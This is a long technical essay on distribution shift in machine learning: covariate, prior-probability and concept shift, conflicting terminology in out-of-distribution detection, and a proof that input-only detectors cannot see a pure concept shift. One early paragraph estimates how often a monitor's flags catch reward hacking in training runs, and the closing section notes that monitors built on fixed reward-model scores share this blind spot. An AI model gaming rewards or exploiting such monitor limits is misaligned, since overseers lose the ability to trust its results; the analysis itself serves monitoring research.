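In the closing list, P(Y|X) is instead fixed while P(Y) changes. P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over all inputs, so it can only change if P(X) does. A change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed is the definition of covariate shift, so the closing list describes a covariate shift that also changes the class frequencies. The two definitions of prior shift can both hold if the classes never overlap. González and colleagues give the example of two classes spread evenly over separate intervals, where each input can belong to only one class, however common that class is.

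Prior shift changes P(Y|X) even though the meaning of the classes stays the same, which makes the change easy to overlook. González and colleagues explain both points, but they get one of their examples wrong. They say that P(Y|X) stays the same when a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 9 is used on binary numbers, which contain only 0 and 1. But a scrawl that could have been a 1 or a 7 in training can only be a 1 in a binary number, so P(Y|X) does change.

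If P(Y|X) stayed the same, 15.4% of the monitor's flags would be right however many it raised. At a flag rate of 22%, the hack rate would then be 3.5%, the figure EM reached after its first round. Under prior probability shift, it is 20%. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, notes that the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates, and that without labels from use, one cannot know in advance which type of shift has occurred. Tasche suggests choosing between them by the direction of causation. Here, hacking shapes the record of a run, which favours prior probability shift. A few labels would be better evidence. Of 20 flagged runs, about 3 would be hacks if P(Y|X) had stayed the same, and about 16 if P(X|Y) had.

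## Concept shift: the relation between input and label changes

Concept shift can make a model wrong even if the inputs stay the same. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who follows property news while looking for an apartment. At first, articles about homes to live in are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. This reverses once the reader has bought a home and started to plan a holiday, although the same kinds of articles keep arriving.

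Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift separately for the two causal directions:

- In X→Y problems, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same.
- In Y→X problems, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays the same.

The property news example is an X→Y problem, because the reader judges each article after it appears. The toy spam filter is a Y→X problem. Suppose spammers learn to avoid the word "prize", so that it appears in 10% of spam instead of 50%, while spam still makes up 40% of mail. Messages containing the word fall from 230 to 70 per 1,000, and 40 of those 70 are spam, so the probability that such a message is spam falls from 0.87 to 0.57. P(X) has changed along with P(Y|X), as it normally does in Y→X problems, because P(X) is an average of P(X|Y) over the classes. Only the X→Y definition, the strict form of concept shift, guarantees that P(X) stays the same.

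Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the strict form with the inputs and training rule from their covariate shift example, where label 1 goes with positive inputs. When the model is in use, the probability of label 1 is the product of a rising and a falling logistic curve, so label 1 goes with a band of inputs around zero. The shift changes the label for an input of 3 from almost always 1 to almost always 0.

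After the shift, a classifier that learned the old rule perfectly is wrong half the time. The inputs x and −x are equally common, and the new rule gives them the same label. The classifier gives them opposite labels, so it gets exactly one of the two wrong.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest type that researchers have tackled so far, and the example suggests why. The corrections for covariate shift and prior probability shift can work with unlabelled inputs from use. In the example, the importance weight q(x)/p(x) is 1 for every input. The classifier also predicts each class as often as before, so the confusion matrix method gives unchanged class frequencies. Both corrections would leave the classifier unchanged, with an error rate of 50%.

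If both factors change, nothing in the training data has to carry over, which is presumably why Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such mixed shifts impossible to solve at the time. But whether a shift counts as mixed depends on how one factorizes the joint distribution. When the spammers avoid "prize", P(Y) stays fixed, so the change is an ordinary concept shift in a Y→X problem. Someone who treated spam filtering as an X→Y problem would see both P(X) and P(Y|X) change and would have to class the same shift as impossible to solve, even though a batch of newly labelled messages would repair the filter in both cases.

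Mixed shifts may also be more common than Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) describe almost all real shifts as an unknown mixture of changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X).

### "Real" and "virtual" drift

Most of the literature uses the older name, concept drift, but with several meanings. In *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat distinguished real from virtual drift. Real drift reflects a change in the world, such as in what people regard as modern music or mean by "liberalism". Virtual drift occurs only in the computer's model of the world, for example because the case descriptions omit a relevant feature or the training examples arrive in a skewed order. They noted that the two are not always easy to separate.

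Gama and colleagues use the same words to distinguish between changes in different probabilities. In their survey, drift is real if P(Y|X) changes, whether or not P(X) does, and "virtual drift" refers to a change in P(X). They also list several other meanings of "virtual" in earlier work. The two schemes conflict when features are missing. For example, the earlier spam filter couldn't see who sent a message, so the apparent rule changed with the mix of senders. Widmer and Kubat would call this virtual drift, because a better description of the messages would make it disappear. Gama and colleagues' definition makes it real drift, because P(Y|X) has changed for the features the filter has.

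"Concept drift" also has a broader sense that covers any change in the joint distribution P(X, Y). Gama and colleagues' survey formally defines it this way, although most of the survey is about changes in P(Y|X). In *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, Webb, Lee and colleagues follow the survey and define a concept as the joint distribution. Under this definition, covariate shift and prior probability shift both count as concept drift, and they call a change in the relation between inputs and classes "pure concept drift". They use "concept shift" differently, to mean applying a model to a different population, such as customers in another region.

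Because researchers disagree about what "concept drift" means, a method advertised as handling it may have been tested only on changes in P(X). It is safer to check which probabilities changed in the tests than to rely on the name.

### An omitted variable

P(Y|X) can change even if nobody changes their mind and no definition changes. Suppose a variable Z affects the label but isn't part of the input. Every case with input x has exactly one value of Z, so

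P(y|x) = Σ P(y, z|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) P(z|x),

where both sums run over the values z. The first step splits the cases with input x into groups by their value of Z, and the second applies the product rule. P(y|x, z) is the full rule, the one a model could learn if it had both variables. P(z|x) is the mix of hidden cases behind a given input. If that mix changes, P(y|x) generally changes too, even if the full rule is constant.

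For example, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the input is "manager with a college degree". Z is whether the person speaks fluent English. In this invented example, 80% of fluent managers and 30% of the others earn more than $50,000, wherever they live. In California 95% of the managers are fluent, so the probability of a high income is

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.775.

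In Puerto Rico 30% are fluent, and it is

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.45.

The best prediction for the same input changes from a high income to a low one. If managers are equally common in both places, P(X) hasn't changed, and this is strict concept shift.

When Z has two values, the change in P(y|x) equals the difference Z makes to the probability of the label, multiplied by the change in Z's frequency among people with that input. Here that is 0.50 × (−0.65), or −0.325. A missing variable therefore does no harm if it is irrelevant to the label once x is known, or if its distribution for each x stays the same. Because the full rule is constant, P(y|x) must also stay between 0.30 and 0.80. If only 10% of Puerto Rican managers earned more than $50,000, a difference in fluency couldn't fully explain it.

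Widmer and Kubat called such a variable a hidden context. In their later article *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996), they describe a system that learned when to move work from overloaded computers to idle ones. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on how much processor, disk and memory its jobs needed, but the system had data only on queue lengths. The same queue lengths could therefore come from an overloaded computer on one day and from one with capacity to spare on another.

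A confounder is a hidden variable that affects both the input and the label. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that a change in the distribution of a confounder can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once, even if the distribution of X and Y for each value of the confounder stays the same. A single cause can therefore produce the mixed shifts that Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside. In one simulation, the confounder's average differs between environments. Y rises with X within each environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

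### A change of definition

The full rule itself changes when a new law redefines fraud. Suppose a bank has to label payments according to the law, and the new law extends fraud to payments that customers are deceived into making. Adding a variable for deception to the input doesn't make the rule constant, because such payments were legitimate before the law changed and are fraudulent now.

If the bank added the date as an input, a single rule could cover both periods, as with the "grue" emeralds. But the bank couldn't learn the part of the rule that applies after the law, because every training example comes from before it. In the income example, by contrast, some Californian managers don't speak fluent English, so a model given fluency as an input can learn from them what to predict in Puerto Rico. In practice, identifying a missing variable that explains the shift matters less than having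 training data that include the variable's other values.

One advantage of a change of definition is that someone usually writes it down. If the bank has recorded which customers were deceived, it can relabel its old payments under the new law without waiting for new ones.

### How often does P(Y|X) change?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for concept shift in five tabular datasets, three from US Census Bureau surveys and two on traffic. They trained 22 kinds of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another.

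To find the cause of a loss in accuracy, they used a method that compares the two places on the inputs they share. It gives each input a weight proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only if x is common in both. A difference in error on this shared set of inputs can't come from different inputs, so the method attributes it to P(Y|X). It attributes the rest of the loss to P(X). The table lists the seven examples the paper presents in detail. The last column shows how well a model configuration's accuracy in the first place predicts its accuracy in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

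| Trained on → used on | Outcome to predict | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
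| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger → older Californians | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is an artificial covariate shift, which the researchers made by changing the mix of ages within California. In the two rows where P(X) accounts for most of the loss, models that did better in the first setting usually also did better in the second. In the other rows, performance in the first setting was a much less reliable guide to performance in the second, though R² doesn't fall steadily as the share due to P(Y|X) rises.

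Liu and colleagues compare 169 pairs of places or years. In their introduction, they attribute most of the accuracy loss to changes in P(Y|X) in 80% of the pairs, but in a later section the figure is 87%. They describe all 169 as pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy. But 169 is also the total number of possible pairs in the six natural settings (50 + 50 + 50 + 13 + 3 + 3), and one of these, New York in 2010 and 2017, lost only 6.4 points, so it is unclear whether the percentages describe all the pairs or only those with large losses.

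A more important reason not to read them as the frequency of concept shift is that the method divides every loss between P(X) and P(Y|X), and prior probability shift changes P(Y|X) too. If high incomes became rarer while high earners and low earners each looked the same as before, part of the loss could still be attributed to P(Y|X).

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Changes in P(Y|X) were again the most common type of shift.

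Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested many more pairs in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). For three of the census datasets, each divided into 51 regions of the United States, they trained on each region and tested on each of the other 50. This gave 2,550 pairs per dataset and 7,650 in total. They compared 22 algorithms on these pairs, in 261,000 configurations. The pairs are far from independent, because each region appears in 100 of them per dataset.

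They also ranked the pairs by how much accuracy was lost to changes in P(Y|X), and measured how much a model improved after further training on 32 labelled examples from the new region. For public health insurance, the average gain was 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs and 1.2 points over all 2,550, so the other 2,050 gained only about 0.2 points on average. This measure is indirect, since a model may not learn much from 32 examples even if P(Y|X) has changed. Still, it suggests that serious changes in P(Y|X) between American regions are concentrated in a minority of pairs, which is easy to miss in a study that selects pairs with large losses.

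Gardner and colleagues found a different pattern in 15 tasks, including hospital readmission, voting and loan repayment. Accuracy on the training population and the change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the new population. This result does not by itself favor prior probability shift over concept shift, because a missing variable can also change P(Y), as it did for the managers. Methods designed to withstand changes in P(Y) did not remove the relationship between the loss of accuracy and the change in P(Y). Gardner and colleagues treat their analysis of the different kinds of shift as exploratory.

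Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding is widespread in such benchmarks. They rely partly on an earlier comparison of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available input did better than models restricted to the causes of the outcome, on both familiar and new populations. This is surprising if causal relations are the stable ones, but it could be explained by the additional inputs carrying information about a hidden variable. The result doesn't rule out other explanations.

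All of this evidence comes from tabular data on subjects such as people and traffic, where missing variables are to be expected. Liu and colleagues think P(Y|X) changes less often for images and text, because people label them from the same input the model receives. This argument is weaker when labels depend on something outside the input, as may be true of the ratings used as proxy rewards.

### What adaptation requires

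In the invented example, no prediction based only on job and education is best in both California and Puerto Rico. Predicting a high income for managers is right for 77.5% of them in California but only 45% in Puerto Rico, while predicting a low income is right for 22.5% in California and 55% in Puerto Rico. Without more information, a model that becomes more accurate in one place becomes less accurate in the other.

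New labels are the most direct evidence of concept shift. Gama and colleagues describe a cycle in which a model makes a prediction and later receives the true label, and the error determines whether the model is updated. The labels may arrive late or not at all. Until they do, the model keeps using the old rule, and a detector that uses only inputs cannot detect a strict concept shift, as a later section proves.

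Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs learned only from a window of recent examples. A narrow window contains too few examples for a stable rule, while a wide one retains outdated examples. FLORA3 therefore adjusted the size of its window. For example, if its accuracy on the last 20 examples was below 70% and falling, it could discard the oldest fifth of the window. It also saved old rules to reuse if a previous context, such as a season, came back.

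No such method works for arbitrary changes. If the correct answer for every input jumps at random between 0 and 1 after each example, yesterday's labels are useless today. Widmer and Kubat's 1996 article reports results by Helmbold and Long on how much change is tolerable. Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate and d the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of possible rules is. A window of the order of

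m = (d/ε) log(1/ε)

examples is enough if the rule changes slowly. Suppose the rule changes a little after each example, so that successive rules disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs. The oldest label in the window is then out of date with a probability of at most mΔ. Keeping this below ε requires Δ to be at most of the order of

ε² / (d log(1/ε)),

which agrees with the limit that Helmbold and Long proved for one of their algorithms. Halving the acceptable error rate cuts the tolerable speed of change to less than a quarter.

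If labels are expensive, it helps to collect them where the relation between input and label has changed most. Liu and colleagues trained one model for California and one for Puerto Rico and compared their predictions. The predictions differed most for certain college-educated workers in occupations such as management, finance and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 chosen at random.

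Zeng and colleagues found that even 32 labels can be useful. They help only if the model already has a good description of each case, because 32 labels are too few to learn a rule from scratch. Even an estimate of a single probability near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with that many labels. Zeng and colleagues wrote out each row of the table as text, used a language model to convert the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They also used 32 labels from the new region to choose the settings for the models they didn't train further.

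The second option is to record the missing variable. Liu and colleagues suspected from the group they had identified that language was involved, so they went back to the census survey and added each person's English proficiency to the input. The loss of accuracy from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, without any labels from Puerto Rico in the training set. However, they had needed labels from Puerto Rico to work out which variable to look for. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so a variable that explains one shift may be irrelevant to another.

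An approximate substitute may be enough. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, restored the upward slope, and adding a variable related to the confounder improved the predictions further. Sometimes an aggregate figure is enough too. If a survey shows that 30% of Puerto Rican managers speak fluent English, the formula for P(y|x) gives the new probability of 0.45 even if nobody knows which ones do.

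Without new labels or the missing variable, a method must assume that something stays the same or changes only within limits. Distributionally robust optimization, for instance, trains a model for the worst case among all distributions within some distance of the training data. In the expanded study by Wang and colleagues, robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model family and its settings mattered more than the size or shape of the set of distributions. Other methods look for relations that are the same in every training environment. Reddy and colleagues prove that under hidden confounding these relations alone don't give the best predictions, and that a model must also learn relations specific to each environment.

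They themselves assume that, for each value of the confounder, the distribution of X and Y is the same in every environment. Some confounder always satisfies this, since the name of the environment can serve as one. The assumption helps with a new environment only if the confounder values there also occurred in training, as they did for fluency in California but not for the new fraud law.

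## How the semantic–covariate split maps onto the older taxonomy

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection sort shifts mainly by what a model should do about them. A survey by Yang and colleagues distinguishes covariate shift, such as a change of style or domain, from semantic shift, where classes appear that were absent from training. A model should keep classifying under covariate shift and abstain under semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* illustrates this with two pictures for a classifier of cats and dogs. The model should still recognize a dog in a raincoat as a dog, but it should abstain on a fox because either label would be wrong.

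These two tasks are usually called generalization and detection. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), for example, assigns corrupted images of known classes to generalization and images of unknown classes to detection. Yang and colleagues make exceptions for some applications, where they would have the model reject inputs from any changed P(X), even if the classes are familiar. For instance, a game-playing system may be useless outside its training environment, and a hospital may want a medical image classifier to answer only for images from the training distribution.

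The two tasks can conflict. Outlier exposure trains a model to be uncertain about extra, unrelated images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that this method improved detection of most semantic shifts but could significantly reduce accuracy under covariate shift.

Detectors may also respond to the wrong kind of shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concluded that detectors intended for semantic shift had mostly relied on covariate shift. They did well when new classes also had a very different style, but much worse when familiar classes had a new style. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded groups of images for both kinds of shift. Detectors did best where the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small, although the size of the semantic shift hardly affected the results of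 two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat.

### New classes in the older taxonomy

Suppose half the training images show cats and half show dogs. After deployment, 40% show cats, 40% show dogs and 20% show foxes, while the cats and dogs look the same as before. P(Y) has changed and P(X|Y) is the same for both known classes, which resembles prior probability shift. But the training set had no foxes, so the ratio q(y)/p(y) is infinite for foxes and the Bayes correction doesn't work.

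P(X) has changed too, because a fifth of the images now show foxes. If no fox could be mistaken for a cat or a dog, the same event resembles covariate shift, because the fox images lie outside the training support and P(Y|X) is unchanged for every image that could have occurred in training.

If some foxes do look like dogs, P(Y|X) can change even for familiar images. For example, a blurred image might be equally probable among foxes and dogs and never come from a cat. Such an image always showed a dog in training, but in use it shows a dog with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds.

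The classical types take the set of possible labels as given, so a new class has no single place among them. Covariate shift is easier to place, but in out-of-distribution detection it often involves inputs that could not have occurred in training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) defines it with P(Y|X) fixed, as usual, but puts the shifted inputs outside the training support. The training data can't confirm that P(Y|X) stays the same there, but people often can, as when they recognize a dog in a sketch as well as in a photograph.

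### What the split leaves out

Yang and colleagues write that a shift can occur in P(X) alone or in both P(Y) and P(X). This leaves no place for strict concept shift, in which P(X) doesn't change. They add that a shift in P(Y) naturally causes one in P(X). This is normally true if each class still looks the same, but it can fail if the labelling rule changes. For example, under a new fraud law, the share of payments classed as fraudulent could rise from 1% to 3% even if customers made the same payments as before.

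A change in the frequency of known classes fits the split poorly. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) simulates a high-threat environment by making 80% of the test files malware. For a driving model that predicts steering angles, it adds sharp turns to the test data and removes stretches of nearly straight road. P(Y) changes in both tests, so both count as semantic shift under Yang and colleagues' formula, which requires only that P(Y) differ.

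However, Yang and colleagues also require that out-of-distribution data share no labels with the training data, and they criticize early benchmarks for mistakenly including images of known classes. By this requirement, none of the malware is out of distribution. Abstaining would also be the wrong response, because users need the scanner most when malware is common. Generalizing as if nothing had changed is better, but the scanner's probabilities would still need correcting for the new class frequencies.

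Jaziri and colleagues exclude label shift from their study, partly because they think it mainly reflects how people curate data, for example by reweighting or mislabelling classes. But a pneumonia outbreak can also cause label shift, without any change in curation. Their other reason, that label shift requires different assumptions and estimation tools, is more convincing.

### How new classes came to be called concept shift

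CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, including dogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in a hundred other classes. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and treated CIFAR-100 as an example of concept shift. They cite the definition by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. But they note that this rarely happens with images, so they require only that P(X) stay approximately the same, in the sense that "superficial, low-level statistics may be retained".

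This change gives the term a different meaning. The best score that Tian and colleagues derived distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 92.3%. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random new image as more unusual than a random familiar one. If P(X) were the same for both collections, the AUROC would be 50% for any score computed from the images.

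The AUROC also gives a minimum for how much the two distributions differ. Let t be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of images. A detector flags some set of images, so its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most t. The area under the ROC curve is therefore at most

1/2 + t − t²/2.

For this to reach 0.923, t must be at least about 0.61. That means some set of images is at least about 61 percentage points more common in one collection than in the other, so it is hard to describe the two collections as having approximately the same P(X).

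Tian and colleagues could reply that only the style has to stay the same. They tried to measure style and meaning separately, using the feature vector **f**, the list of numbers with which the network describes an image. For each class j, the network also has a weight vector **w**ⱼ, at an angle φⱼ to the feature vector. Their combined score is

‖**f**‖ · (maxⱼ ‖**w**ⱼ‖ cos φⱼ − averageⱼ ‖**w**ⱼ‖ cos φⱼ).

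The first factor, the length of the feature vector, is used as the covariate shift score. The second, which measures how clearly one class stands out, is used as the concept shift score. On CIFAR-100, the concept score reached 91.3%, but the covariate score also reached 89.1%, although the style was supposed to be nearly constant. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the paper's example of covariate shift, the covariate score reached 76.8% and the concept score 73.8%. The intended score was higher each time, but only by two or three points, so the scores hardly separate the two kinds of shift.

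In another experiment, they sorted the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by how close their names were in meaning to the CIFAR-10 class names. For example, "pickup truck" is close to "truck", while "sunflower" is not. Detection became easier as the names became less similar.

Strict concept shift would produce no such trend. Suppose the owner of a photo archive decides to file seaplanes under "ship" instead of "airplane". The same photographs arrive as before, so both scores keep the same distribution, and the AUROC is 50% however many seaplanes there are. The concept score depends on the class the model predicts, which the new filing rule doesn't change. Success on CIFAR-100 shows that a detector can detect new kinds of image, but it isn't evidence that the detector would respond to a change in how familiar images are labelled.

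It isn't clear that P(Y|X) differs between the two collections, because the training data don't determine P(Y|X) for a sunflower. Tian and colleagues infer a difference from the lack of shared classes. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between the old and new rules, is arbitrary if some inputs lie outside the training support. One can extend the old rule to label a sunflower "sunflower", in which case nothing has changed, or "truck", in which case the rule has changed, and both extensions agree with the training data. P(Y|X) is certain to differ only if the old rule's labels were restricted to the ten CIFAR-10 names.

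Chen and Xia propose a measure that avoids this problem. It pairs training inputs with deployment inputs, favouring pairs that are close together, and averages the difference between the two labels in each pair. By this measure, sunflowers would count as concept shift, because any CIFAR-10 image paired with a sunflower has a different label.

But the measure can also be large when the rule hasn't changed. Suppose the label is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, every training input is −0.1, and every input in use is 0.1. The two inputs in every pair then have different labels. The measure therefore doesn't isolate changes in the rule, though it is useful for bounding a model's error, which is its main purpose in the paper.

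### Conflicting definitions

Some later papers apply the formula for strict concept shift to new classes. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unchanged, but they test detectors on images from other datasets. One detector, which uses a CIFAR-10 classifier's highest class probability as its score, distinguishes photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 93.7%, which would be impossible if P(X) were unchanged. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* avoids this contradiction by allowing P(X) to change or stay the same, but its example is the fox, for which the old P(Y|X) may be undefined.

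*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review for safety engineers, gives the classical formulas for label shift and strict concept shift but classifies both as semantic shift. It also illustrates label shift with a new class, although its formula for label shift covers changes in the frequency of known classes.

This grouping could mislead someone writing a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Tests of semantic shift detection mostly use new classes. The writer might conclude that a monitor that passes them can detect every kind of semantic shift, including a change in the rule that assigns labels to inputs when the inputs themselves stay the same. No monitor can detect that change from the inputs alone.

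Hodge and colleagues also describe a version of the split for reinforcement learning. Sensory shifts change what the system observes, as when a car trained by day drives at night. Semantic shifts change how the environment behaves, for example when the tyres have less grip. A change in the reward belongs to neither category.

Researchers also disagree about whether semantic shift involves training data at all. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) discusses detectors built on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Users type in the classes they care about, and the detector should flag images of anything else. CLIP's training data may well have included foxes, but a fox still counts as out of distribution if the user lists only cats and dogs. Adding "fox" to the list removes the shift without changing the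 model or the images.

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines semantic and covariate shift without using labels. It divides an image into low-frequency components, which give its broad shapes and shading, and high-frequency components, which give its fine detail. Semantic shift changes the distribution of the low-frequency components, while covariate shift changes the distribution of the high-frequency components given the low-frequency ones. Both are changes in P(X). Taken literally, these definitions would make dimming the lights a semantic shift, and a new bird species that differed only in the fine pattern of its feathers a covariate shift.

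*Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) describes covariate shift as the appearance of new environmental features, but its formula holds P(X|Y) fixed while P(X) changes. P(X) can then change only if P(Y) does, so the formula describes prior probability shift. The paper's "correlation shift", in which a misleading link between inputs and labels disappears while P(X) stays the same, is close to strict concept shift.

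In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) define semantic shift as any change in P(Y) but discuss it in terms of unseen classes. They accept that models should be insensitive to covariate shift, but argue that a separate detector should monitor for it because a gradual change in a sensor can be an early warning of unreliable predictions.

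The classical terms are also still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts into covariate, label and concept shift, and one of its examples of concept shift is two classes merging into one when the labels change.

| Source | Covariate shift | Other kinds of shift |
|---|---|---|
| *The Best of Both Worlds* | P(X) changes through noise or corruption | Semantic: inputs from no known class |
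| *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* | Fine detail changes, given the broad shapes | Semantic: broad shapes change |
| Wang and colleagues, first definition | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) fixed | Semantic: P(Y\|X) changes, P(X) fixed |
| Wang and colleagues, second definition | Attributes that don't affect the class change | Semantic: attributes that determine the class change |
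| Miyai and colleagues | Inputs come from a different domain | Semantic: classes missing from the user's list |
| *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) fixed | Semantic or concept: P(Y\|X) changes, P(X) may change |
| Hodge and colleagues | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) fixed | Semantic: includes label shift and strict concept shift |
| *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* | P(X) changes, P(X\|Y) fixed | Correlation: a misleading link disappears, P(X) fixed |
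| Gabetni and colleagues | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) fixed | Semantic: P(Y) changes, with unseen classes |
| Jaziri and colleagues | P(Y\|X) fixed, inputs outside the training support | Semantic: new classes; label shift excluded |
| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | A separate category | Label: P(Y) changes, P(X\|Y) fixed. Concept: P(Y\|X) changes |
| *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* | P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) fixed | Label: P(Y) changes, P(X\|Y) fixed |

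### The case for the split

The semantic–covariate split suits tasks in which an input's correct label hardly ever changes. A photograph of a dog will still show a dog next year. If every possible image had one permanent label, every shift would be a covariate shift in the classical sense, including the arrival of fox images. The classical taxonomy would then give no guidance on when to abstain. The semantic–covariate split adds this guidance by separating inputs whose correct label the model can give from the rest.

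Wang and colleagues' second definition of the split is sounder than their first. It describes each image by its attributes. Semantic attributes, such as the shape of a bird's beak, determine the class, while covariate attributes can vary without affecting it. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the semantic attributes, and covariate shift is a change in that of the covariate attributes. Either shift can occur without the other. For a driving system that has learned to recognize cars by day, a bicycle by day is a semantic shift, a car at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

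This definition fits the experiments on new classes without requiring P(X) to stay the same. It still excludes strict concept shift because it assumes that the class is a fixed function of the semantic attributes. It also counts a change in the frequency of known classes as semantic shift if those classes have different attributes.

Checking each axis separately can miss a change in how the attributes combine. One of Wang and colleagues' test sets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Suppose half the birds in training are waterbirds, all on water, and half are landbirds, all on land. In use, the proportions are the same but every bird is on the other background. Neither the distribution of birds nor the distribution of backgrounds has changed, so there is no shift under the definition. Yet a classifier that had learned to look only at the background,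 and so was always right in training, would now misclassify every bird.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single best way to describe distribution shift, and they propose a performance measure that depends less on the type of shift. It counts a model as right if it accepts an input and classifies it correctly, or if it flags an out-of-distribution input that it would have misclassified. A model that accepts a dog in a raincoat and classifies it as a dog is therefore counted as right. Calling a seaplane an airplane after the archive's rules had changed would count as an error only if someone had supplied the new label.

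## Why a detector that sees only inputs cannot see a pure concept shift

An input-only detector raises alarms based on the inputs that arrive in use, without their labels. Many drift monitors work this way because labels are slow or expensive to get. In a strict concept shift, P(X) stays the same, so the detector raises alarms exactly as often as before.

To prove this, suppose the detector takes a batch of n inputs, computes a number T from them and raises the alarm if T exceeds a threshold c. Its designer sets c so that 5% of batches from the training distribution cause a false alarm.

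1. The formula for T determines which batches cause an alarm, and the shift doesn't change the formula.
2. The probability of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities of all those batches.
3. If the inputs are independent, a batch has probability p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(xₙ) in training and q(x₁)q(x₂)…q(xₙ) in use. Neither product contains a label.
4. In a strict concept shift, q(x) = p(x) for every x, so the two products are equal.
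5. The sum in step 2 is therefore still 5%.

The proof puts no condition on T, so neither a larger batch nor a more powerful model helps. T can use random numbers, and it can depend on the training data, including the training labels, because these stay the same after the shift. The argument also works when the inputs are not independent, as in a time series, as long as the distribution of whole sequences stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a short version of the same argument.

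For strict concept shift, an input-only detector with a 5% false-alarm rate does no better than rolling a twenty-sided die for each batch and raising an alarm on every 1. Over 20 batches, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%, so an alarm soon after a concept shift is weak evidence that the detector responded to the shift.

### Scores from a fixed model

Most detectors don't work on the raw inputs. They use a score that a trained model computes, which can make it seem as if they had some access to the labels. But once training is over, the score is just another function of the input:

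- Softmax confidence is the highest class probability that the network gives for x.
- A distance score measures how far the network's features for x lie from those of the training data.
- Disagreement in an ensemble compares the predictions of several models for the same x.
- An explanation divides the prediction for x into contributions from its features.

Each of these can be part of T, so the proof covers them all. It also covers a reward model's score if the reward model is fixed. The proof stops applying if someone retrains one of the models on new labels, because that model's outputs then depend on those labels.

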